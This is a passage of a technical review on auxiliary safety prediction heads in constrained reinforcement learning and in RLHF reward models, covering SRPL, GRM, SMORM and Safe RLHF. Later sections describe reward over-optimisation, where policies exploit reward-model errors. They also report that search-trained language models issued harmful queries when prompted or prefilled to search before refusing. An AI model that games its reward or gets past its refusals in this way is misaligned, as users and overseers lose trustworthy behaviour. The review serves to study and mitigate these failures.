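Suppose the robot is four steps from the station. Driving straight gives an average return of 0.68 but ends in a collision one time in four, so its expected undiscounted cost is 0.25. A detour that adds one step is always safe and returns 0.9⁴, or 0.656. An agent that maximizes only reward drives straight. An agent limited to an average of 0.1 collisions per run has to take the detour.

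Lagrangian methods replace the budget constraint with a penalty in the objective. They maximise J(π) − μ(J_C(π) − β), where the multiplier μ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. In this example, the detour becomes the better choice once μ exceeds about 0.09. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is instead designed to keep every policy update within the budget. Both approaches need an estimate of future cost, which usually comes from a second value function called a cost critic or safety critic.

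Unlike a constraint, a safety head that only shapes features doesn't change which policy counts as best. A robot whose features represent danger very well may therefore still drive into a pallet if the collision reduces its reward only slightly.

### Why reward can leave danger poorly represented

Violations are rare, which makes learning harder. If the warehouse robot collides once per 1,000 steps, about 77% of training batches of 256 independent steps contain no collision. A head that always predicts zero cost would be right 99.9% of the time.

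Adding a large penalty to the reward can make an agent so cautious that it rarely reaches its goal. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a DQN agent on a small grid-world island, where entering the water ends the episode with a penalty. The agent sees an image of the whole grid and trains on four different maps, so it can't memorise one route. After its early failures, it gave low values to every state, safe or not. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ran out, so it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal.

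A second agent also received the distance from each cell to the nearest water. It learned low values for cells at the water's edge and high values further inland, kept exploring, and found the best policy. The experiment shows that this information is useful, but the researchers supplied the exact distances, so it doesn't show that an agent can learn them.

The usual remedies also have problems. Periodically resetting the network, which can undo the influence of early experience, caused significantly more failures on the island without much improvement in performance. Lowering the cost limit didn't help either. On a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, CPO with a limit of 0.01 learned to keep the hand still.

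### Four safety targets on one run

An engineer can turn the same cost signal into several prediction targets. The simplest is the immediate cost of an action, with the loss

$$L = \big(\hat c(S_t, A_t) - C_{t+1}\big)^2$$

A head for discounted future cost works like a value head, with cost in place of reward and a bootstrapped target:

$$L = \big(V_C(S_t) - [C_{t+1} + \gamma V_C(S_{t+1})]\big)^2$$

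For the probability of failure within the next H steps, the label y is 1 if a violation occurs in that time and 0 otherwise. The head outputs a probability p and trains on the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The last target is the number of steps until the next violation, δ. The head outputs a probability q_k for each possible number of steps k up to a horizon H, and its loss is

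$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}[\delta = k]\,\log q_k(S_t)$$

The indicator is 1 for the number of steps that actually passed and 0 for every other number, so the loss is small when the head gave the actual number a high probability. If no violation follows, the label is H.

The table shows the labels for the run in which the robot clips the pallet and delivers on the seventh step. The discount factor is 0.9, the failure label has a horizon of 2 steps, and the horizon for counting steps is 5. The future-cost column gives the full discounted sum, which the bootstrapped target approximates.

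| Step about to happen | Return | Immediate cost | Discounted future cost | Failure within 2 steps | Steps until violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drives forward | 0.531 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 3 |
| 2. Drives forward | 0.590 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Hits the pallet | 0.656 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Backs away | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (none) |
| 5. Lines up again | 0.810 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (none) |
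| 6. Drives forward | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (none) |
| 7. Delivers | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (none) |

The return rises smoothly through the collision at step 3, so that column doesn't reveal it. Immediate cost marks only the collision step. The other safety targets also mark the steps leading up to it, which gives the encoder more examples of danger from each rare event. With a horizon of 40, these targets can mark up to 40 states for one collision.

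These labels come from one run, but a head learns their average over many runs. If the robot hits the pallet in a quarter of its runs, the discounted future cost just before the pallet is 0.25. A state that always leads to a collision on the fourteenth step from now has nearly the same value, 0.9¹³ or 0.254, although the robot still has plenty of time to turn. A distribution over steps distinguishes the two situations if its horizon is at least fourteen steps. It gives a 25% probability of a collision on the next step in the first situation, and a 100% probability of one on the fourteenth step in the second.

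Of the four targets, only the immediate cost of a given action is independent of what the robot does afterwards. Once the robot has learned to steer around pallets, its old labels for the other three are too pessimistic. Faulty cost labels would corrupt all four targets.

### Three ways to connect a safety prediction

Papers use similar language for three designs that affect the agent differently.

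| Design | What the safety loss trains | How the prediction can change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gradient | The agent's encoder and the safety head | Through the features, even if nothing uses the head's output |
| Predictor as input | A separate network | The policy receives the prediction as extra inputs |
| Read-only head | Only the head, because of a stop-gradient | A rule uses the head's output to change the choice of action |

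Only the shared-gradient design tests whether predicting danger improves the encoder. A separate predictor has its own path from the observation, so unlike a read-only head, it can detect a pallet even when the policy's encoder has discarded the information about it.

### Safety losses that train the shared encoder

A power-grid controller provides a direct example of reward and safety critics on one encoder. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, trained agents to reroute electricity by switching connections in simulated grids. The cost at each step combines the share of lines above their capacity with the share of connection points whose voltage is out of range. One critic estimates future reward, the other estimates future cost, and the encoder trains on both losses:

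$$L_{\text{enc}} = L_{\text{reward critic}} + \lambda L_{\text{safety critic}}$$

The weight λ rises when the predicted cost exceeds a threshold. A separate penalty on the policy discourages actions whose predicted cost is above the same threshold.

The closest thing to an ablation adds this whole safety package to ACE, an existing agent that gets action suggestions from a language model. The table shows how long the grid survived and how often any line or voltage was outside its limits.

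| Measure | 36-bus grid, ACE | 36-bus grid, with safety critic | 118-bus grid, ACE | 118-bus grid, with safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 619 | 684 | 190 | 271 |
| Steps with an overload | 1.38% | 1.50% | 0.85% | 0.49% |
| Steps with a voltage violation | 2.46% | 3.67% | 6.79% | 3.11% |

Both grids survived longer, but violations became more frequent on the smaller grid and less frequent on the larger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety critic sometimes penalised harmless actions on the small grid, and that its guidance was more useful on the larger grid because there were many possible actions to choose from. The results tables don't show how much results varied between training runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

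The published settings also make it unclear what the comparison tested. A sigmoid function keeps the safety critic's output below 1, and the threshold is exactly 1. As described, the policy penalty is therefore always zero and λ never changes from its starting value. The safety critic could then affect the policy only through the shared encoder, or not at all if λ started at zero. The code may differ from the description, but the results can't be confidently attributed to the shared gradient.

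The sepsis study by Liang and colleagues attaches a head that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after the first 72 hours in intensive care. The reinforcement learning reward covers only survival or death within those 72 hours, so the head adds information about later harm. It trains with a cross-entropy loss on the patient's state at the end of the 72 hours. The head therefore learns nothing from the most urgent cases, the patients who die before then.

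The researchers first train the encoder with the mortality head's loss and with reconstruction and dynamics losses. They then freeze it while they train the treatment policy and value functions, and finally fine-tune everything together, with a lower learning rate for the encoder. This schedule prevents early, unreliable value gradients from changing the encoder's features.

On the main hospital dataset, the learned policy had an estimated value of 0.679, compared with 0.528 for the clinicians' decisions. On two other datasets, the values were 0.634 against 0.521 and 0.604 against 0.534. These estimates come from a model fitted to past records, and the policy wasn't used to treat patients. When predicting mortality for one patient who later died and one who survived, the model ranked the first as higher risk 88.6% of the time, against 86.7% for the best competing model. The main comparisons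 vary the clinical notes and the handling of missing measurements but keep the mortality head, so they don't show how much the head contributed.

A further experiment shows why a harm-predicting head can't replace a constraint. The learned policy broke rules based on sepsis-treatment guidelines in 13.1% of its decisions, compared with 7.9% for the clinicians. When Liang and colleagues treated those violations as a cost and limited it with a budget, the violation rate fell to 5.3%, while the estimated value fell only to 0.662.

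The cleanest test of a shared gradient is an older study that is less clearly about safety. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor-critic agent A3C a head that predicts how close the agent is to the end of an episode. The head shares all of A3C's layers except the outputs, and the agent never uses the prediction to act, so any difference from plain A3C comes from the extra gradient.

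With three seeds per condition and an auxiliary weight of 0.5, the head clearly improved rewards in two Atari games and a two-legged walking task, but made little difference in the other Atari games. It also sped up learning in a small version of the bombing game Pommerman and led to a better final policy there against the stronger of two opponents. A weight of 1 made learning worse in preliminary tests.

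However, an episode can end in success as well as failure, so for the warehouse robot, this head would learn to recognise an imminent delivery. The head also mostly learns how much time has passed, because its label at step i is i/N, where N is the average length of the last 100 episodes. A run that ends in a crash on step 3, when the average is 7, gets a final label of 0.43 instead of 1. Kartal and colleagues first tried the actual episode length, which would have labelled the crash correctly, but it gave no significant improvement. They measured only reward, so the gains are not evidence that the agents became safer.

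### SRPL gives the policy a danger forecast

The strongest results for a learned safety prediction come from Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), a design by Mani and colleagues that doesn't share gradients. A small separate network, the steps-to-cost model, predicts a distribution over the number of steps until the next violation. The policy receives this distribution alongside its usual inputs, or alongside the encoder's features when the observations are images.

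After each episode, the program works backwards and labels every state with the number of actions before the next violation, or with the horizon if none followed. The horizon is 40 or 80 steps, grouped into bins of four, so the policy gets 10 or 20 extra inputs. The model trains on recent experience from several versions of the policy, because data from only the latest version would cover too few states, and very old data would reflect the failures of a policy that behaved differently.

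The researchers added SRPL to four constrained algorithms that learn from fresh experience and ran each with five seeds. In the one manipulation task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen towards a target orientation, and dropping the pen counts as a failure. The table gives total failures during training and the final return.

| Algorithm | Failures without SRPL | Failures with SRPL | Return without SRPL | Return with SRPL |
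|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 5,311 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 3,831 | 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 7,893 | 8,800 |

CPO dropped the pen 28% less often while its return rose by 73%, so it didn't become safer by staying still. All four algorithms improved on both measures, although some of the gains in return are small compared with the spread between runs. In a driving simulator, CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47% and its total cost during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. On three walking robots, the improvement was less complete, sometimes in safety and sometimes in return.

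SRPL also helped when the agent learned from images. Mani and colleagues compared CPO with and without SRPL on PointGoal1, a navigation task, for three kinds of sensor. Cost is per 100 steps of training.

| Sensor | Return, CPO | Return, with SRPL | Cost, CPO | Cost, with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser range readings | 6.45 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Depth images | 3.78 | 9.44 | 1.91 | 1.66 |
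| Colour images | 2.54 | 8.13 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

These costs fell by 7%, 13% and 15%. The paper lists reductions of 20%, 27% and 30%, which match the fall in the part of each cost above 1.0. The allowed budget is probably 1.0, since 10 per episode would be 1.0 per 100 steps if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. With colour images, the fall of 0.30 is smaller than the reported spread of either condition (0.33 and 0.37), so the gain in return is more convincing than the gain in safety.

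The steps-to-cost model transferred to a related task. The researchers trained it on a task where the robot had to press the right buttons, froze it, and used it to train a new policy on PointGoal1. This policy learned faster than CPO alone, but training the model from scratch on PointGoal1 gave a better final result because hazards are distributed differently there. Fine-tuning the transferred model matched that result and brought costs under control sooner.

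In an ablation, giving the policy the probability of failure under the current policy did not help. The paper attributes this to CPO's cost critic, which already estimates much the same thing. A full distribution over steps to cost did help, even when trained only on the current policy's runs, and training it on data from many policies worked best. These results make it less likely that any extra network with an extra input would have done as well, though a single probability is a much smaller input than a distribution. Training on shuffled steps-to-cost labels would be a stricter control.

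Mani and colleagues note that their model can rate a state as safe when a hazard is already unavoidable but lies beyond the prediction horizon. This happens, for example, when a robot enters a long one-way aisle with a hazard at the far end. Lengthening the horizon isn't an easy fix, because results in the driving simulator stopped improving at about 50 steps. They also note that the method ignores degrees of harm, so brushing a box and hitting a person get the same label.

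### SRPL on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested SRPL in simulations built from real traffic recordings. They trained five constrained algorithms, with four seeds, on 5,000 scenarios each from Waymo Open Motion and NuPlan. The table shows the average cost per scenario and the share of scenarios in which the car reached its destination, without and then with SRPL.

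| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo success | NuPlan cost | NuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

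Cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons, but success also improved in only four of those seven. P3O was the only algorithm to improve on both measures in both datasets. CPO agents, which had improved greatly on the pen task, became more cautious and finished fewer trips. On NuPlan, SRPL more than doubled the cost of two algorithms. Results were similarly mixed when the researchers trained agents on one dataset and tested them on the other.

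The paper reports that many of these differences are statistically significant, but its tests use the 1,000 validation scenarios as the sample, not the four training seeds.

SRPL helped more clearly when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the distance sensor. Plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise, while the cost of CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. SRPL also made the steering and acceleration outputs vary less under noise. The study used only Gaussian noise, which poorly imitates fog or a dirty lens.

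The predictor has to run whenever the car drives, unlike an auxiliary head that is discarded after training. Each prediction took 52 milliseconds on average. That would be about half the time available in a car that makes ten decisions a second, though the paper calls it minimal.

### A cost head that only reads the features

The read-only design appears in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* by Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026). Their agent is a transformer that learns by imitating recorded teachers. On a new task its weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through the history of earlier episodes in its input. A single extra layer predicts the immediate cost of each action from the transformer's features u:

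$$L_{\text{cost}} = \big(\hat c(\text{sg}(u_t), A_t) - C_{t+1}/c_0\big)^2$$

The constant c₀ puts costs on a common scale, and sg is the stop-gradient that keeps this loss out of the transformer. The agent then uses the predicted costs to adjust its action probabilities:

$$\pi_\mu(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\mu\,\hat c(a)}$$

Suppose the robot would drive straight with probability 0.8, at a predicted cost of 1, and take the detour with probability 0.2, at a predicted cost of 0. The probability of driving straight falls to 0.60 with μ = 1 and to 0.35 with μ = 2. The multiplier μ starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds its budget, and falls after one that stays below it. The method, called A-Lag, can therefore become more cautious without retraining.

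Across five environments with three seeds, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD, the same kind of agent without the cost head. Its final return was lower in four environments, by 5–7% in three and by 18% in Ant. It exceeded its budget less often in four environments, though the difference was negligible in one of them (13.7% against 13.9% of episodes), and more often in HalfCheetah (15.8% against 12.3%). It did not achieve both fewer violations and a higher return in any environment.

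Average cost, violation rate and violation size can also move in different directions. In Ant, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%, but A-Lag's violations were about twice as large, so the two methods had about the same average excess over budget.

Using the cost predictions accounts for only the last 2.6 points of that fall in Ant's violation rate. With the multiplier held at zero, A-Lag ignores its cost head, and the stop-gradient prevents the cost loss from shaping the features, so it should behave like Safe AD. Yet it violated the budget in only 21.0% of episodes. Most of the fall probably comes from variation between training runs. Clipping all gradients together could also have let the cost loss shrink the transformer's updates despite the stop-gradient.

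The cost head also predicts cost only one step ahead, so it could make the robot swerve just before the pallet but could not make it choose a different aisle. Kwon and colleagues add that the head learns only from actions the teacher took, so its estimates for other actions may be poor.

### How much of this evidence concerns shared gradients

None of these six studies cleanly isolates the effect of a safety loss on a shared encoder and then counts violations. Kartal and colleagues isolate the gradient's effect, but their prediction target tracks time more than danger. Zhang and colleagues use real costs and a shared encoder, but they change several things at once and get opposite safety results on two grids. The main clinical comparisons all include the mortality head, so they can't isolate its effect. SRPL and its driving study test whether a policy does better when it receives a forecast,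 and A-Lag tests whether adjusting actions by their predicted cost helps.

SRPL's success is therefore weak evidence for adding a safety head to the robot's encoder. It does show that steps until a violation can be a learnable and useful quantity. Whether an encoder improves by learning to predict it is a separate question, which an engineer could answer by training four versions of the robot:

| | Policy doesn't receive the prediction | Policy receives the prediction |
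|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient below the safety head | Baseline | Effect of having the forecast |
| Safety loss trains the encoder | Effect of the shared gradient | Effect of both |

All four versions need the same head, labels, constraint and seeds, and the program should clip the safety head's gradient separately. A fifth version could train the encoder on shuffled steps-to-cost labels as a control. The engineer should count deliveries and collisions during and after training. If the shared gradient reduces collisions, a probe can help check whether the encoder holds more information about danger.

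## Auxiliary heads on reward models for language models

Sensors can detect when the warehouse robot delivers a parcel or hits a pallet, but not whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmful. Engineers therefore train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is also an encoder with a head, and researchers have added auxiliary heads to reward models for much the same reasons as they have to agents.

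### From human comparisons to a score

In the standard design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, an engineer takes a language model and adds a small linear head that turns its final hidden state into a single number. The hidden states are the features here. People compare two answers to the same prompt x, and the model trains on the pairwise loss

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

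where r is the score, y_c is the answer people chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the difference into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so a score by itself doesn't say whether an answer is good.

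Reinforcement learning then trains a policy, usually another language model, to write answers that score highly. The reward arrives at the last token, so without discounting or a penalty for drifting from the original model, it is the whole return from every earlier token. If the reward model overrates a 200-token answer by 2 points, the return that the value function should predict is 2 points too high at every token. Adding an auxiliary head to the value function can't correct this, because even a perfect value function would predict the faulty scores. GRPO has no value function, but the error still affects the policy's training, and GRPO's normalisation can magnify even a slight overrating, as it did with the prediction reward.

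Training also makes such errors more common, because it reinforces the answers that the reward model overrates. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected answers that policies wrote during training and checked the reward model's comparisons against those of a larger "gold" model. The two models agreed on 76% of pairs when the answers contained only tokens that were plausible given the reward model's training data. Agreement fell to 58%, not far above guessing, for answers with tokens outside that data, and such answers became more frequent as training went on. Researchers use the term reward over-optimisation for cases where the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls.

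### Keeping the text head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, blame part of the problem on the new head. It starts with random weights, and its gradients can distort features that the language model learned from a vast amount of text. Their method, GRM, keeps the model's original head for predicting text and trains it alongside the reward head:

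$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c \mid x)\big)$$

Here π(y_c | x) is the text head's probability for the chosen answer. The default α of 0.01 corresponds to an auxiliary weight λ of about 0.01. With β = 0.1, the text loss for long answers is roughly a tenth of the ordinary next-token loss. For example, an answer with log-probability −100 has a text loss of about 10. This probably explains why the ordinary loss worked about as well when the researchers reduced α to 0.001.

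The warehouse robot's distance head was meant to add information to the encoder, whereas the text head is meant to preserve information the encoder already has. Lyle and colleagues used heads for a similar purpose, training them to reproduce the heads' own initial outputs.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to care about these features. It compares reward models that have a separate head with ones that derive the score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In its simplified setting, the second kind does no better than chance on tokens absent from training, while a separate head can still generalise through the hidden states, but only if those states remain informative.

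The table shows how often reward models with 2 billion parameters picked the answer that people preferred. One test set comes from the same source as the training data, and the other two, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, have different prompts and answers.

| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen encoder | Ordinary training | With text head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Same source | 62.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
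| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Same source | 63.9% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2% | 69.1% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Same source | 63.8% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

The text head helped in every row, and at the two larger sizes it helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The evidence for distortion itself is weaker. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training did worse than a frozen encoder on HHH-Alignment, as the theory predicts, but the two did equally well on MT-Bench. With more data, ordinary training did better than the frozen encoder in every comparison.

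On the safety questions of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, adding the text head raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 74.7% to 83.6% with 40,000 training pairs, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.8% with 400,000. There is little reason to expect the text head to make a reward model better at judging safety when training pairs are plentiful.

One variant trained the text head on an equal amount of general text from websites, papers and books instead of the preferred answers. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as the preferred answers. With 40,000, it gave half of the gain from preferred answers on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. Much of the benefit therefore comes from continuing to predict text of any kind, which fits the idea that the head preserves features.

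### Tests of over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of paid human judges. They trained reward models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. In the best-of-n test, a language model wrote up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer. With the larger reward model, the selected answers reached an average gold score of about 1.5 when the model had a text head, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training.

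The difference was larger in reinforcement learning with PPO. Under the ordinary reward models, gold scores began to fall early while the reward models' own scores kept rising. With the text head, both rose. This remained broadly true when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels. GPT-4o, judging responses to 100 prompts, preferred the policies trained with the text head by 68% to 27% in one set of comparisons and 73% to 21% in the other.

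These PPO runs used no penalty for drifting from the original model, although most RLHF systems use one. This makes the test severe and probably exaggerates how much an engineer with a well-tuned penalty would gain.

Later results are less favourable. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one collection of comparisons and optimised policies on prompts from another. GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in the best-of-n test as selection became stronger. They also found GRM unstable, with RewardBench scores that ranged from about 45 to 65 and were always below those of ordinary training. But they tried text weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the original study had already found 0.1 too high, so only the result at 0.01 contradicts the earlier one, for reasons that are unclear.

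Dai, Chen and colleagues kept a text head on their reward models too, but they also used it to estimate whether each token the policy generates could have come from the reward model's training data. If not, their method, BSPO, replaces the value function's target for that token with the lowest possible return, so the policy learns to avoid text that the reward model can't score reliably. Gold scores rose steadily under BSPO with all three sizes of reward model. Most of the rival methods over-optimised, even though they used the same reward models, which were also trained with the text loss. So a text head can reduce over-optimisation, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

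### Several attributes on one encoder

A single score does not show why an answer is good, so some reward models predict several ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, and train on the squared error of each. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that models of this kind have topped RewardBench several times. Their weakness is that careful ratings of each attribute cost much more to collect than choices between two answers.

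SMORM, the method that Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose, trains both kinds of head on one encoder f:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)]\big) + \big\|W_M^\top f(x',y')-a\big\|^2$$

Here w_S and W_M are the weights of the pairwise and attribute heads, and a contains the human ratings of an answer y′ to a prompt x′. The two losses can use different examples. With 40,000 comparisons and about 20,000 rated answers, the pairwise head of a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 71.0% on RewardBench, up from 64.2% when trained without the attribute head. Its safety score rose from 66.2% to 81.1%, although harmlessness was not among the five rated attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity).

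The attribute head also benefited from sharing its encoder with a pairwise head, improving from 66.0% to 79.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's claim that a 7B model outperforms a 70B one is true, but the difference is small (89.0% against 88.8%).

In these comparisons, the joint model also trained on more text than either model alone, so the ratings may not explain all of the improvement. The over-optimisation tests on unfamiliar prompts controlled for this by using only rated answers already in the comparison data, and there SMORM beat both ordinary training and GRM. No one ran a control with shuffled ratings.

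In SMORM's theory, adding a second head always reduces the error of both heads, provided that one setting of the encoder can fit both sets of labels. This condition amounts to having no gradient bias, in the sense used earlier for noisy gradients. It may nearly hold for correctness and helpfulness, but that is much less obvious for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the best answer on one scale can be the worst on the other.

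### Separate models for reward and cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, avoid a shared encoder by training two independent models. Annotators rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asked how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins the first ranking and a refusal wins the second. Annotators also label each answer as safe or unsafe, with 14 categories of harm to check. The reward model uses the ordinary pairwise loss. The cost model adds the safety labels:

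$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here y_h is the more harmful answer, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, whereas the reward score has no such zero point. The first term still pushes the costs of two harmless answers apart, so the difference between costs of −1 and −3 may mean very little.

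The policy then maximises reward while keeping its average cost below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier as in the control tasks with cost critics. An average can hide serious failures. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

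SMORM computes all its scores in one pass through one network, and its heads can learn from each other's data. Safe RLHF needs two networks, but keeping them separate prevents training on harmlessness from damaging the features used for helpfulness. SMORM can average its heads' scores, which lets a strong attribute make up for a weak one, whereas Safe RLHF's constraint on cost is meant to stop helpfulness from offsetting harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is stricter about individual answers, giving no reward to an answer with a safety score of zero, however helpful it is.

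*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that read both images and text, is the closest available experiment to a comparison of separate models and a two-headed model trained on the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels. It tested three reward models on pairs with clearly different ratings. A single head predicted the overall preference correctly 79.1% of the time. Helpfulness and harmlessness heads that were frozen before a small network learned to combine them reached 85.5%, and training everything jointly reached 96.3%. Joint training also raised accuracy on harmlessness from 87.9% to 92.6%. This favours joint training, but helpfulness and harmlessness shared an encoder in both multi-head designs, so this comparison can't show whether separate encoders would have been better.

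### Neurons that serve both helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for signs of conflict inside the encoder. They trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. The models trained on both had a single scoring head rather than two. The table gives their accuracy on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous.

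| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The specialised models had mostly learned to prefer refusals or to prefer answers. The mixed model did better overall than either, but on each kind of request it did worse than the model specialised for that kind.

For each specialised model, Tanwar and Atanasova then selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own type of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections shared about half of their neurons, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons per layer. The researchers then set the activations of groups of these neurons to zero in the mixed model.

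| Neurons silenced | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter to the mixed model, but that doesn't mean they cause a conflict. To test this, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the two specialised models tended to change accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the score was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence of conflict comes almost entirely from eight harmlessness tasks.

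The paper also concludes that neurons for one objective suppress the other, but damage to the model could explain the result more simply. Silencing the harmlessness model's selected neurons lowered its accuracy on requests it should refuse from 98.7% to 71.2%, and raised its accuracy on requests it should answer from 5.8% to 32.8%. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if any strongly biased model were damaged.

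The single score is the most important detail for someone deciding whether to share an encoder, because objectives that conflict over a feature under one head can both benefit from it when each has its own head. Suppose a feature measures how fully an answer complies with a dangerous request, and its value is 1 higher for a detailed answer than for a refusal. With a single head of weight 1, a helpfulness comparison pushes that difference up with a strength of 0.27, while a harmlessness comparison pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. With separate heads, weighted 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, both comparisons push the difference up with a strength of 0.27, because both heads can use a feature that separates compliance from refusal.

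The study is thus a stronger argument against a single mixed score than against a shared encoder. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) offers similar evidence. Using the reward model released by Yang, Ding and colleagues, it found a better trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals when that model scored only the harmless prompts and a separate harmfulness score was used for the rest. Two heads on a shared encoder could still interfere where they need different features, and results from models as small as GPT-2 may not carry over to larger ones. Where missing a harm would be serious, separate models are the cautious choice until someone compares them directly with two heads on a shared encoder.

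### A penalty on a harmful direction

Hidden states can also supply part of the reward without any auxiliary head. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer questions with a search engine, rewarding correct answers in the right format. The trained models still refused harmful requests about as often as before. But when a short prompt or a prefilled opening made them search before they could refuse, they issued a series of harmful queries. In these cases, they scored up to 68.6% (Qwen) and 69.6% (Llama) lower on search safety than the original models.

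The researchers averaged the original model's hidden states at the start of harmful searches and of benign ones, and took the difference as a "harmful search" direction. Over 200 training steps, the models' hidden states under the trigger moved about 2.5 times as far along this direction as the original models' did. Adding or subtracting the direction in the original models' hidden states changed how safe their queries were, so the direction has some causal influence on behaviour.

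They then repeated the training with a penalty:

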